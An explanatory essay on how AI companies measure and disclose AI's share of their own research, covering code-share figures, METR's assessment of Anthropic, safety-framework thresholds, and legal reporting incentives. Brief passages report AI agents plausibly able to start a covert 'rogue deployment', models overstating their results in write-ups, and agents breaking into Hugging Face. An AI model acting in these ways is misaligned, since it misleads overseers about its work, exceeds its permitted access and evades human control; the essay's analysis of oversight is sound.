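*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable systems, which then make further improvements. Limited computing power could slow this loop. But even if the pace of progress only doubled, a legislature that took two years to pass a law would face what used to be four years of change in that time. Faster research could also bring AI's benefits sooner, including better defenses against attacks. Chan and colleagues consider the overall effect unclear, partly because safety is harder to measure than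 capability and may therefore be harder to speed up.

Automation also changes how much checking is needed and how much of it people can do. AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can easily read, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI systems also leave fuller logs than people do. It matters who reads those logs, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies.

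### What the published figures measure

The best-known figures are the shares of companies' code that AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar statements from OpenAI (80%) and Google (75% of new code, with engineers approving it).

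Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The term comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks that AI researchers do and rates AI's part in each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, there is little or no human involvement.

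More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at level 3 or above, and AI collaborated on roughly two-thirds of it without leading. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the August ratings. Bodkin and colleagues say that a person can approve AI's work at level 4 without understanding it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time, agents would be doing 3.1/4.1, or about 76%, of the work. If it were worth a tenth as much, their share would be 0.31/1.31, or about 24%. OpenAI does not say how much an hour of agent time is worth relative to an hour of a researcher's time, but it does report that more than half of the successful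 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Some statements contain no numbers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it called the model "instrumental in creating itself", R&D World reports. The company explained that early versions had helped debug training, manage deployment and diagnose test results. This work was useful, but a reader who saw only the quoted phrase might think the model had designed its own successor.

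Outside tests measure what models can do, which is different from what companies use them for. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Epoch AI set a harder task in October by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Models may also overstate AI's contribution when a company asks them to rate how much of the work AI did.

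### Why a share of code is not a share of research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 40 go into writing code and 60 into choosing a question, designing the experiment, watching it run and interpreting the results. If AI does 90% of the coding, it replaces 36 hours of human work. If people then spend 8 hours reviewing the AI's code, the project takes 72 hours of human time, so each researcher can finish about 1.4 times as many projects. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, each researcher could finish at most 100/60, or about 1.7, times as many.

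The share of code written by AI can also understate AI's influence on research. An AI system that chose every experiment but wrote no code would have a share of zero. OpenAI's data suggest that this isn't happening yet, since high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows how much work AI can do while people still make the important choices. The company gave Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each team by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential it closed. Two people closed about 23% in a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly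 to full-scale models.

Anthropic's figures are also smaller when they measure something closer to research progress. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing gives an increase of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. In March it asked 130 employees on research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was four times as much, which the company also thought was somewhat too high.

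Even if the fourfold estimate were right, it would not show how much faster AI was improving. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very skeptical of that estimate. It roughly guesses that progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast, and says the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies a figure of around eight. So the same survey answer could mean that Anthropic was far from doubling its progress or close to it.

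### METR's access to Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the most informative study so far. A small team from METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's test results for released and unreleased models, along with its computing, staffing and survey data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

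The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Progress is also easiest to see on well-defined tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that qualification when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

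METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions. Readers know how much evidence is missing only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

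### How the legal incentives reach a laboratory

An AI company has less reason than most software firms to worry about whether a person or an AI wrote its code. The software it uses to train models stays on its own computers, where trade secret law can protect it either way. Copyright matters mainly for products the company distributes, such as Claude Code, and for code that leaks.

The requirement that an inventor be human probably also gives AI companies only a weak incentive to understate how much of their research AI does. A patent on a training method would reveal the method to competitors, and the owner would struggle to find out whether a rival was using it inside a private data center. A company that keeps the method secret for these reasons never has to say who conceived it. The incentive would be stronger for an invention that rivals could copy and outsiders could inspect, such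 as a chip design.

Trade secrecy has a larger effect, but as with other software, it discourages companies from disclosing details more than headline figures. The details worth hiding include which experiments AI runs well and how a company organizes its agents. AI companies are also secretive about much more than automation. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracks the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, model sizes, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

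Lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful when describing how little people check AI's work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. In a case like that, a company's saying that nobody reads its code would help the plaintiff more than its saying that AI writes the code.

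Some OpenAI employees have nevertheless been candid. Bodkin and colleagues quote the researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another employee, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Employees may not have asked a lawyer before posting, so their remarks can reveal things an official report would phrase more cautiously.

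### Safety frameworks and the factor of two

AI companies also face an incentive that other firms do not. Several have published safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and list the safeguards the company will adopt when a model reaches them. Some of these thresholds concern a model's ability to do AI research.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for how much a model speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 the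 company announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Whether such a system is described as an intern or a mid-career engineer could therefore affect what OpenAI has to do under its framework.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI, rather than growth in computing power, is plausibly responsible.

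A threshold like this leaves room for judgment. Suppose a company's models now gain 21 points a year on some index. If the earlier rate was 10 points, progress is 2.1 times as fast and the company has crossed the threshold. If it was 12 points, progress is 1.75 times as fast and the company has not. The company chooses the index and the baseline period, and decides how much of the increase to attribute to computing power. A company just above the threshold has an incentive to choose assumptions that put it just below, much like an employer that lowers a hiring score's weight from 34% to 33%.

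California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear whether courts would enforce every promise in a framework or only those about the catastrophic risks the law defines. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it may be able to move an inconvenient threshold openly instead of misdescribing its research. The penalty is small for a company of this size, which would probably lose much more by slowing down.

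Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. The public version said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

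The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the company's view that it might already have passed the relevant number, and it made AI's effect sound smaller than the private report did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

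This is the closest thing to documented understatement among the figures on AI research, and the reason for it is unknown. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid declaring that it had reached a threshold, to keep information from rivals, or to state its best guess. It also gave METR the private version and let METR publish the comparison, which a company trying to conceal the difference would be unlikely to do.

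Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in early November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Under the ruling in the Alphabet case, that wording could mislead investors if Anthropic had already met it. But the threshold depends on what Anthropic itself observes or expects, so an outsider cannot establish from METR's report whether the company had met it.

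Anthropic's February 2026 report had rested on weaker evidence. The question then was whether its model could easily automate an entry-level researcher's job, and according to METR (2026), the answer depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, a difference of about 6 percentage points. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the published evidence. The miscount made automation look less advanced, though nothing suggests it was deliberate.

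### Whether the laboratories went quiet

Anthropic kept disclosing how much work Claude does after the Claude Code leak of March 2026 and Edward Lee's advice to stop boasting, which suggests that worries about copyright do not govern what AI companies say. It published the figure of more than 80% for May. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged production code. The estimate of 26% followed in September and the figure of over 90% in October. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September post an "unusually granular picture" of automated AI research.

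Investor demand partly explains this. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and both companies sell the coding agents they were describing. But a company that cared only about impressing investors would have little reason to report that its agents often need help or that its productivity figures are inflated.

Safety commitments are another likely reason the companies published their reports. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their own successors. A company that believes this, or wants regulators to think it does, has to publish something. Both reports also came soon after a summer of security incidents, which gave the companies a reason to show that they were paying attention.

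Reliance on trade secrets best explains which facts the companies publish and which they withhold. The public got a figure of 26%, while Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence. These explanations are compatible, and none of them rules out an effect from the law, because nobody knows what the companies would have published if AI-written code clearly qualified for copyright.

The largest gap in the published figures is human checking. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic report how often people intervene in an agent's work, but not how often anyone inspects or understands the result. An engineer who rejects a program because it crashed counts as intervening, even if they never looked at the code. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, described a scale of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at step 3, where people manage agents by exception. That suggests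 people read only a small part of the output, but no published figure shows how much they read.

### What the law requires companies to report

None of the main rules on advanced AI requires a company to report the share of its research that AI does. They do require some information about internal use, meaning a company's use of its own models, often before release.

| Rule | What it requires on internal use | Who receives it |
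|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework covering risks from internal use, and regular summaries of the company's assessments of those risks | The public gets the framework and a state emergency office gets the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, after amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law | The public and a new state office |
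| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A description of how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or test other models | The European Commission's AI Office |

The summaries required by SB 53 cover catastrophic risk, so a company could send California a complete one without mentioning how much of its code AI systems write. If the company's framework has a threshold for AI research, the summary might discuss whether a model has reached it, but the public would not see this because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. The company may also redact trade secrets from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

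The EU code comes closest to covering the automation of AI research, because a company that signs it must tell the AI Office how it has used a model to develop other models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the code gives companies a recognized way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The description doesn't have to include numbers. A company could write that its researchers "use the model extensively for coding and analysis", which would be equally true whether the model did 30% or 90% of the work. The report is also due only when the company puts a model on the European market, and its staff may have been using that model for months by then.

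### Proposed measures

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, intended for use together because each has weaknesses. Several do not require anyone to decide whether a person or an AI system wrote something. A company can count its researchers, record how they spend their time and calculate its capital share, the portion of its research budget that goes to computing instead of salaries. If it spends $100 million on researchers and $900 million on computing, the capital share is 90%. If spending on computing rises to $1.9 billion and spending on researchers stays the same, the share becomes 95%.

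Such figures are harder to distort by careful wording than a claim about authorship, and investors or tax authorities may already receive some of them. But they are also harder to interpret, because the rise from 90% to 95% could mean that AI agents had taken over work from people or that the same people were running larger experiments.

Other measures concern human control. Companies could list what their AI systems may do without permission, record how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and count AI systems' attempts to subvert the research. After finding a serious defect, they could check whether a person or an AI system had reviewed the work and how long the defect went unnoticed. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share the most sensitive results only with auditors or governments.

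Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are easy to collect but unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI while believing it had made them about 20% faster. In a 2026 METR survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

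Repeating the trial has become difficult. A fair comparison requires randomly assigning some tasks to be done without AI, and METR (2026) found that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so results from those who remain understate how useful it is. METR believed that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not measure the gain reliably.

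Public code offers some evidence that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. Bodkin and colleagues studied changes to open-source AI projects and found traces of AI use in 17% of the changes by the second quarter of 2026. They call this a minimum, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace, and note that people may have incentives to make AI's contributions less visible. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. The decline suggests people are paying less attention to each line, but review inside a private laboratory could be better or worse.

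One proposal is a comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor picks an important piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it at short notice and without AI help. If they can't, work that depends on that research stops until they can. The auditor doesn't need to know what percentage of the research AI wrote, so the company gains nothing by understating that figure.

Nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI company yet. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if one piece of work in ten would fail an audit, a pilot would need at least 22 audits to have a 90% chance of finding a failure, since the chance of all 22 passing is 0.9^22, or about 0.10. They estimate that this would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. They want the auditors to select the projects because a company could choose only those it understands best.

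Epoch AI's list of tasks may help make companies' figures comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic both used it in their September reports, only about three months after Epoch AI proposed it. But OpenAI used the list's categories to sort its agents' output by type of work, while Anthropic used its scale from 0 to 5 to rate how much of the work AI did. Outsiders can therefore tell what OpenAI's agents spend their time on and how often Claude leads at Anthropic, but not which company has automated more of its research.

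## Proposals to make accurate reporting less costly

A shared list of tasks makes honest figures easier to compare, but doesn't reduce what a firm loses by publishing them. In the break-even model, a firm expects to gain by understating AI's role if the chance of exposure, p, is below (H − D)/(H + S), where H is the value of a right reserved for human work, D is the value that remains after honest disclosure and S is the sanction. Lawmakers can reduce the loss from honest disclosure by raising D, or make understatement riskier by raising p or S. They can also let firms report AI's work to someone who has no say over the right, so that an accurate report doesn't reduce the right's value.

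### Patents without named inventors

If an honest applicant got the same patent as everyone else, D would equal H and the break-even probability would fall to zero. In 2026 two patent lawyers proposed a way to achieve this by having Congress let owners apply without naming an inventor. They worry that a patent is invalid, and can't be corrected, if AI supplied part of the conception.

The proposed amendments would replace "individual" with "inventive entity", a term that could include an AI system, in section 100 of the Patent Act, which defines an inventor, and section 135, which covers derivation proceedings. They would repeal section 115, which requires applicants to name the inventors and each inventor to sign an oath or declaration, and remove the oath from section 116 on joint inventors. Section 118 now lets a company apply for a patent if the inventor has transferred the invention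 to it or has a duty to do so. The amendments would let any "legal or equitable owner" apply, even if no human inventor had ever held the rights.

The drug company Insilico Medicine has reported using AI to identify a protein, TNIK, as a target for treating a lung disease and to find a new molecule, rentosertib, that blocks it. Researchers chose which regions of the protein to target, then made and tested the candidate molecules. Under current law, a company in this position has a reason to emphasize its researchers' choices. Under the proposal, it would get the same American patent whether it credited the researchers or the AI system.

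A drug company that also files in Europe would still have to name a person there, because the European Patent Convention requires applicants to designate a human inventor. The company would therefore keep much of its motive to understate AI's role. Courts would also have to decide who owns an invention that no person conceived, since the user, the user's employer and the AI supplier could all claim it.

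The plan might face a constitutional challenge, because the Constitution lets Congress protect the discoveries of "Inventors", and James Madison defended the clause by referring to the claims of individuals. The lawyers reply that the clause doesn't expressly require a human inventor, and that the appeals courts in Stephen Thaler's two cases relied on the wording of statutes.

Critics can object that the plan would create more monopolies on output that costs little to produce. The system that designed the antibiotic DN1 generated nearly thirty million candidate structures, and a company could try to patent thousands of such candidates. Fees and the requirements that each invention be useful and not obvious would limit this. Supporters can answer that testing a drug is expensive even though the idea for it may not be, and that few investors would pay for clinical trials without a patent. This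 argument is much stronger for drugs than for software or simple mechanical devices.

If a patent no longer depended on who conceived the invention, nobody would verify who did. Applicants would have less reason to lie about AI's role but also less reason to keep records of it, so AI's share of the work could stay hidden. The patent office could ask about AI's role and promise that the answer would not affect the patent, though companies might still answer vaguely to protect trade secrets.

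The lawyers considered a simpler change, which would keep the inventors' names but stop courts from invalidating a patent because AI had contributed. They rejected it partly because it might tempt people who had invented nothing to exaggerate their contributions.

### Treating human and AI contributions as equivalent

Mukherjee and Chang propose a broader reform they call functional equivalence. If a firm has kept reasonable records and still can't separate what people did from what AI did, the law would treat the two contributions as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibility.

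Copyright law would presume that the person who directed the AI system is the author. An applicant would have to name that person, keep logs of prompts and edits and details of the model, and certify that a human reviewed and approved the final work. Clear evidence that AI produced the work without meaningful human direction would defeat the presumption. In patent law, the inventor would be whoever directed the discovery, checked the result and turned it into a working invention. That person would have to tell the patent office about any material AI involvement.

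For partly human work, this could bring D close to H. With the invented values H = 100 and S = 40, raising D from 30 to 90 would lower the break-even probability from 0.5 to about 0.07. But a work that AI made on its own would still get no protection, so its owner would have a strong reason to exaggerate someone's involvement. The owner might claim that an employee who asked for a manual and approved it ten minutes later had "directed" its creation. A firm whose records clearly separated the AI-written chapters could also gain by having staff and AI revise those chapters together until nobody could tell who wrote what.

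The required logs partly answer the objection that firms would stop recording who did what. But Mukherjee and Chang themselves say that logs record inputs and outputs and cannot show where an idea came from, and that people can manipulate measures such as the number of edits. The Copyright Office would receive a certificate of human approval, and an opponent in a lawsuit could check the logs behind it, but AI's share of an approved work could remain hidden.

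Functional equivalence could also weaken rewards for people. Suppose an illustrator charges $500 for a picture and an AI system can make a similar one for $5. A publisher that wants to stop others from copying the picture has a reason to hire the illustrator, because copyright would protect little or none of the AI version. If both pictures got the same protection, the publisher would lose this reason. Mukherjee and Chang respond that the rights would still belong to people, namely those who direct AI. They concede that their principle might encourage cheap, predictable inventions over foundational research and make culture more uniform.

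One proposal is that some industries could compensate accident victims from a fund without deciding who was at fault, as the United States does for certain vaccine injuries. A firm would then have little reason to misstate AI's role. But the fund would need to verify only the injury, not the cause of the error, so its records might contain little about AI.

### Copyright misuse and consumer protection

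In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Noti-Victor proposes making concealment riskier through copyright misuse, a doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner has abused. Claiming rights over material that belongs to the public can be a form of misuse, and he argues that presenting an AI-generated work as entirely human-made should count as such a claim. An owner who did this could not enforce the copyright even in the parts that people had created.

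The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026) describes copyright misuse as grounds for a lawsuit that could lead to a financial penalty. But courts normally treat misuse as a defense, so it would mostly help people whom the copyright owner had already sued. The defense is also temporary, because the owner can usually enforce the copyright again after ending the misuse and its effects.

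The doctrine would mainly deter owners who had done some of the work themselves. With the usual numbers, the threat of losing the whole copyright, instead of only the AI-made part, lowers their break-even probability from about 0.64 to 0.5. For a wholly AI-made work, it stays at about 0.71 because there is no human-made part to lose. Defendants would check the owner's account through discovery, so misrepresentations about works that never lead to a lawsuit would remain hidden.

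The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, could take action over some of those works. It can act against a company that misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, including by omitting important facts. Noti-Victor proposes that it target cases in which people buy a book or song believing that a human made it. According to The Regulatory Review, he notes that the FTC's AI cases have focused on matters such as competition and personal data rather than hidden authorship.

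One objection is that publishers have never had to reveal ghostwriters. Noti-Victor answers that many consumers have ethical and aesthetic reasons to prefer human work, and that art depends partly on both author and audience being human. This argument is persuasive for a memoir but much weaker for accounting software, because its buyers mostly care whether it works.

The FTC can demand internal records, so it could check a company's account without waiting for a copyright suit. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless the company broke a specific rule or order, so S may be small. Its authority also wouldn't cover AI use that doesn't matter to consumers, including most work inside a research laboratory.

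### Marks and labels on AI output

Provenance marks raise p by attaching information about a file's origin to the file. A picture might carry digitally signed data naming the AI system that made it, or a watermark that people can't see but software can detect. The EU and California now require suppliers of many AI systems to add such marks, and some EU rules also require whoever publishes the material to label it visibly.

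| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| EU: tell users they are dealing with a chatbot, and label deepfakes and some AI text on public matters | August 2, 2026 |
| EU: add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| California: add hidden marks to AI-generated images, audio and video | August 2, 2026, with broader rules from September 30, 2026 |
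| California: large platforms must detect provenance data | January 1, 2027 |
| California: new cameras and other recording devices must offer a hidden mark | January 1, 2028 |

The last two dates come from a 2025 amendment, summarized in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. In the EU, a company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). Enforcement is split between the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities and, for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

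Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that a voluntary EU code generally requires two layers of marking, and a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Suppliers that follow the code must also provide a detection tool, normally free, and make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027.

California's original law covered only AI services with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The state removed that threshold in September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) adds that the hidden mark must now show whether AI created or altered the file, but that suppliers no longer have to offer users a visible label.

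These marks could help a copyright examiner. If the Copyright Office checked every picture it received and 80% of marks survived editing, the chance of exposure would be 0.8. That would be enough to deter even the owner of a wholly AI-made picture, whose break-even probability is about 0.71. If examiners checked only half the pictures, the chance would fall to 0.4, too low to deter an owner with D = 30. Some applicants would also switch to AI systems that add no marks, or remove the marks they found.

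The main objection to a bare "AI used" label is that it does not show how much AI did. A photograph counts as "altered" by AI whether AI replaced only the sky or everything except one face. An early draft of the EU code would have made publishers distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" material. Freshfields reports that the final version dropped this requirement, though its three optional icons include one for fully AI-generated content and one for AI-modified content. Marks on individual files can be more informative. If 150 of a magazine's 200 pictures carry one, a reader knows that AI contributed to at least 75% of them, but not how much work people put into each.

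The EU's rule on public-interest text also gives publishers a reason to overstate human work. A publisher need not label an AI-written article about health policy if a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the review must be substantive, and any material AI change after sign-off voids the exception. But the code does not require publishers to record each review. A regulator could ask for the publisher's procedures and the responsible editor's name and still not know whether anyone had read a particular article carefully.

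The EU duty to mark AI output does not cover source code, so marks will reveal little about AI research. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* explains that the Commission's guidelines treat code as a technical output unlikely to mislead users. The exclusion probably covers comments inside the code but not separate documentation, so a supplier may have to mark an AI-written user guide but not the program itself.

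The AI Act also requires systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically, which would give investigators better records than a label would. But this requirement will not apply until December 2, 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), and a laboratory's internal coding system would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

### Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

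Marks and sanctions leave people a reason to hide AI use from anyone who might penalize them. The United States reduced a similar problem in aviation by letting pilots report mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood when they could descend, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting program. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA began handling the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

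A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts can contact the person for details, then remove identifying information and return a dated slip as proof of the report. The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA discovers the violation in another way, it can still record it but will normally waive the fine or suspension, so reporting is safer for the pilot than staying silent. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found another violation by that person in the previous five years.

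The system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. This is weak evidence that protection from punishment increased reporting, because air traffic also grew, filing became easier and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programs. Denmark offers a clearer comparison. In 2001 it guaranteed air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most errors they reported. Their reports rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Errors are unlikely to have increased sixtyfold, so most of the change was probably in reporting.

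The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gave American hospitals a different kind of protection. A hospital can send reports and analyses of medical errors to a federally listed patient safety organization, which looks for patterns across hospitals. The Act makes this material confidential, and a patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain it for a malpractice suit. The lawyer can still obtain the ordinary medical record, so a hospital cannot hide the original facts by sending a copy of the record to a safety organization.

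The evidence that this Act increased reporting is weak. Federal inspectors reported in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organization and that nearly all of those found it valuable. These findings don't show that hospital staff reported a larger share of errors.

An earlier federal inspection suggests that fear of punishment only partly explained underreporting. It examined harm to Medicare patients in October 2008, shortly before the Act's detailed rules took effect, and found that staff had reported only about 14% of cases. Staff had not thought they needed to report most of the others. Employees could similarly underreport AI work if they are unsure whether a chatbot's suggestion counts, even if they are completely protected.

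### Confidential statistics on AI's work

Voluntary reports like those in aviation would help collect incidents, such as an employee approving AI-written research without understanding it, but they would be less useful for measuring how much work AI does. NASA warns that its reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people did not report it.

The Census Bureau is a better model for collecting statistics. Federal law forbids it from using a company's answers for anything except statistics, and courts cannot make the company hand over its own copy of the census form. The Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI. If it also asked what share of their code AI had written, a company could answer "80%" without having to give the form to an opponent in a copyright case. The opponent could still demand the prompts and logs.

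Confidentiality is harder to maintain when only a few companies report. If three AI companies reported their shares and the government published an unweighted average of 60%, a company that reported 80% would know that the other two averaged 50%. If only two companies reported, each could calculate the other's exact figure. The government might have to publish broad ranges or wait until the figures were no longer commercially sensitive.

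Protection from lawsuits would not prevent careless estimates, so inspectors would need to compare a random sample of tasks with the companies' logs. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the state has adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. These standards may help produce inspectors who can do this work. The logs could still omit work that employees did through personal AI accounts.

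A strict guarantee of confidentiality would also prevent safety regulators from acting on what one company reported. If a laboratory told a statistical agency that AI was doing nearly all of its research with almost no human checking, the regulator would see only the industry's total. Aviation excludes the most serious cases, accidents and crimes, from its protection. A system for AI could similarly exclude serious incidents, but companies would then have a reason to describe incidents as minor.

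### Protection for laboratory staff

An employee who knows that a laboratory's figures are wrong can expose them even if outsiders have no access to the laboratory, which raises p. The AI Office now has a tool for reporting possible violations of the AI Act. The European Commission says that people working with AI suppliers can use it securely and that the office will keep the information confidential. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report such violations from dismissal and other retaliation. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report but would usually have to rely on American law for protection.

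This could help the AI Office check what companies tell it about their internal use of AI. If a company reported under the EU code for general-purpose models that a model only helped with coding, an employee who had seen the model run most of the experiments could tell the AI Office that the report was misleading.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public from catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Engineers in other roles have to rely on California's general protections for people who report suspected violations of the law.

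Understating an automation figure often breaks no law, so an employee who reveals it may have no protection. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in a June 2024 open letter, arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct while many risks from AI were not yet regulated. A federal bill introduced in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report certain dangers as well as violations, but it does not appear to have passed.

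Secrecy agreements can also discourage staff from speaking out. OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take back former employees' vested shares if they criticized the company, until it abandoned the practice in May 2024. But companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their research methods secret, so a law could protect confidential reports to a regulator without letting employees publish the details.

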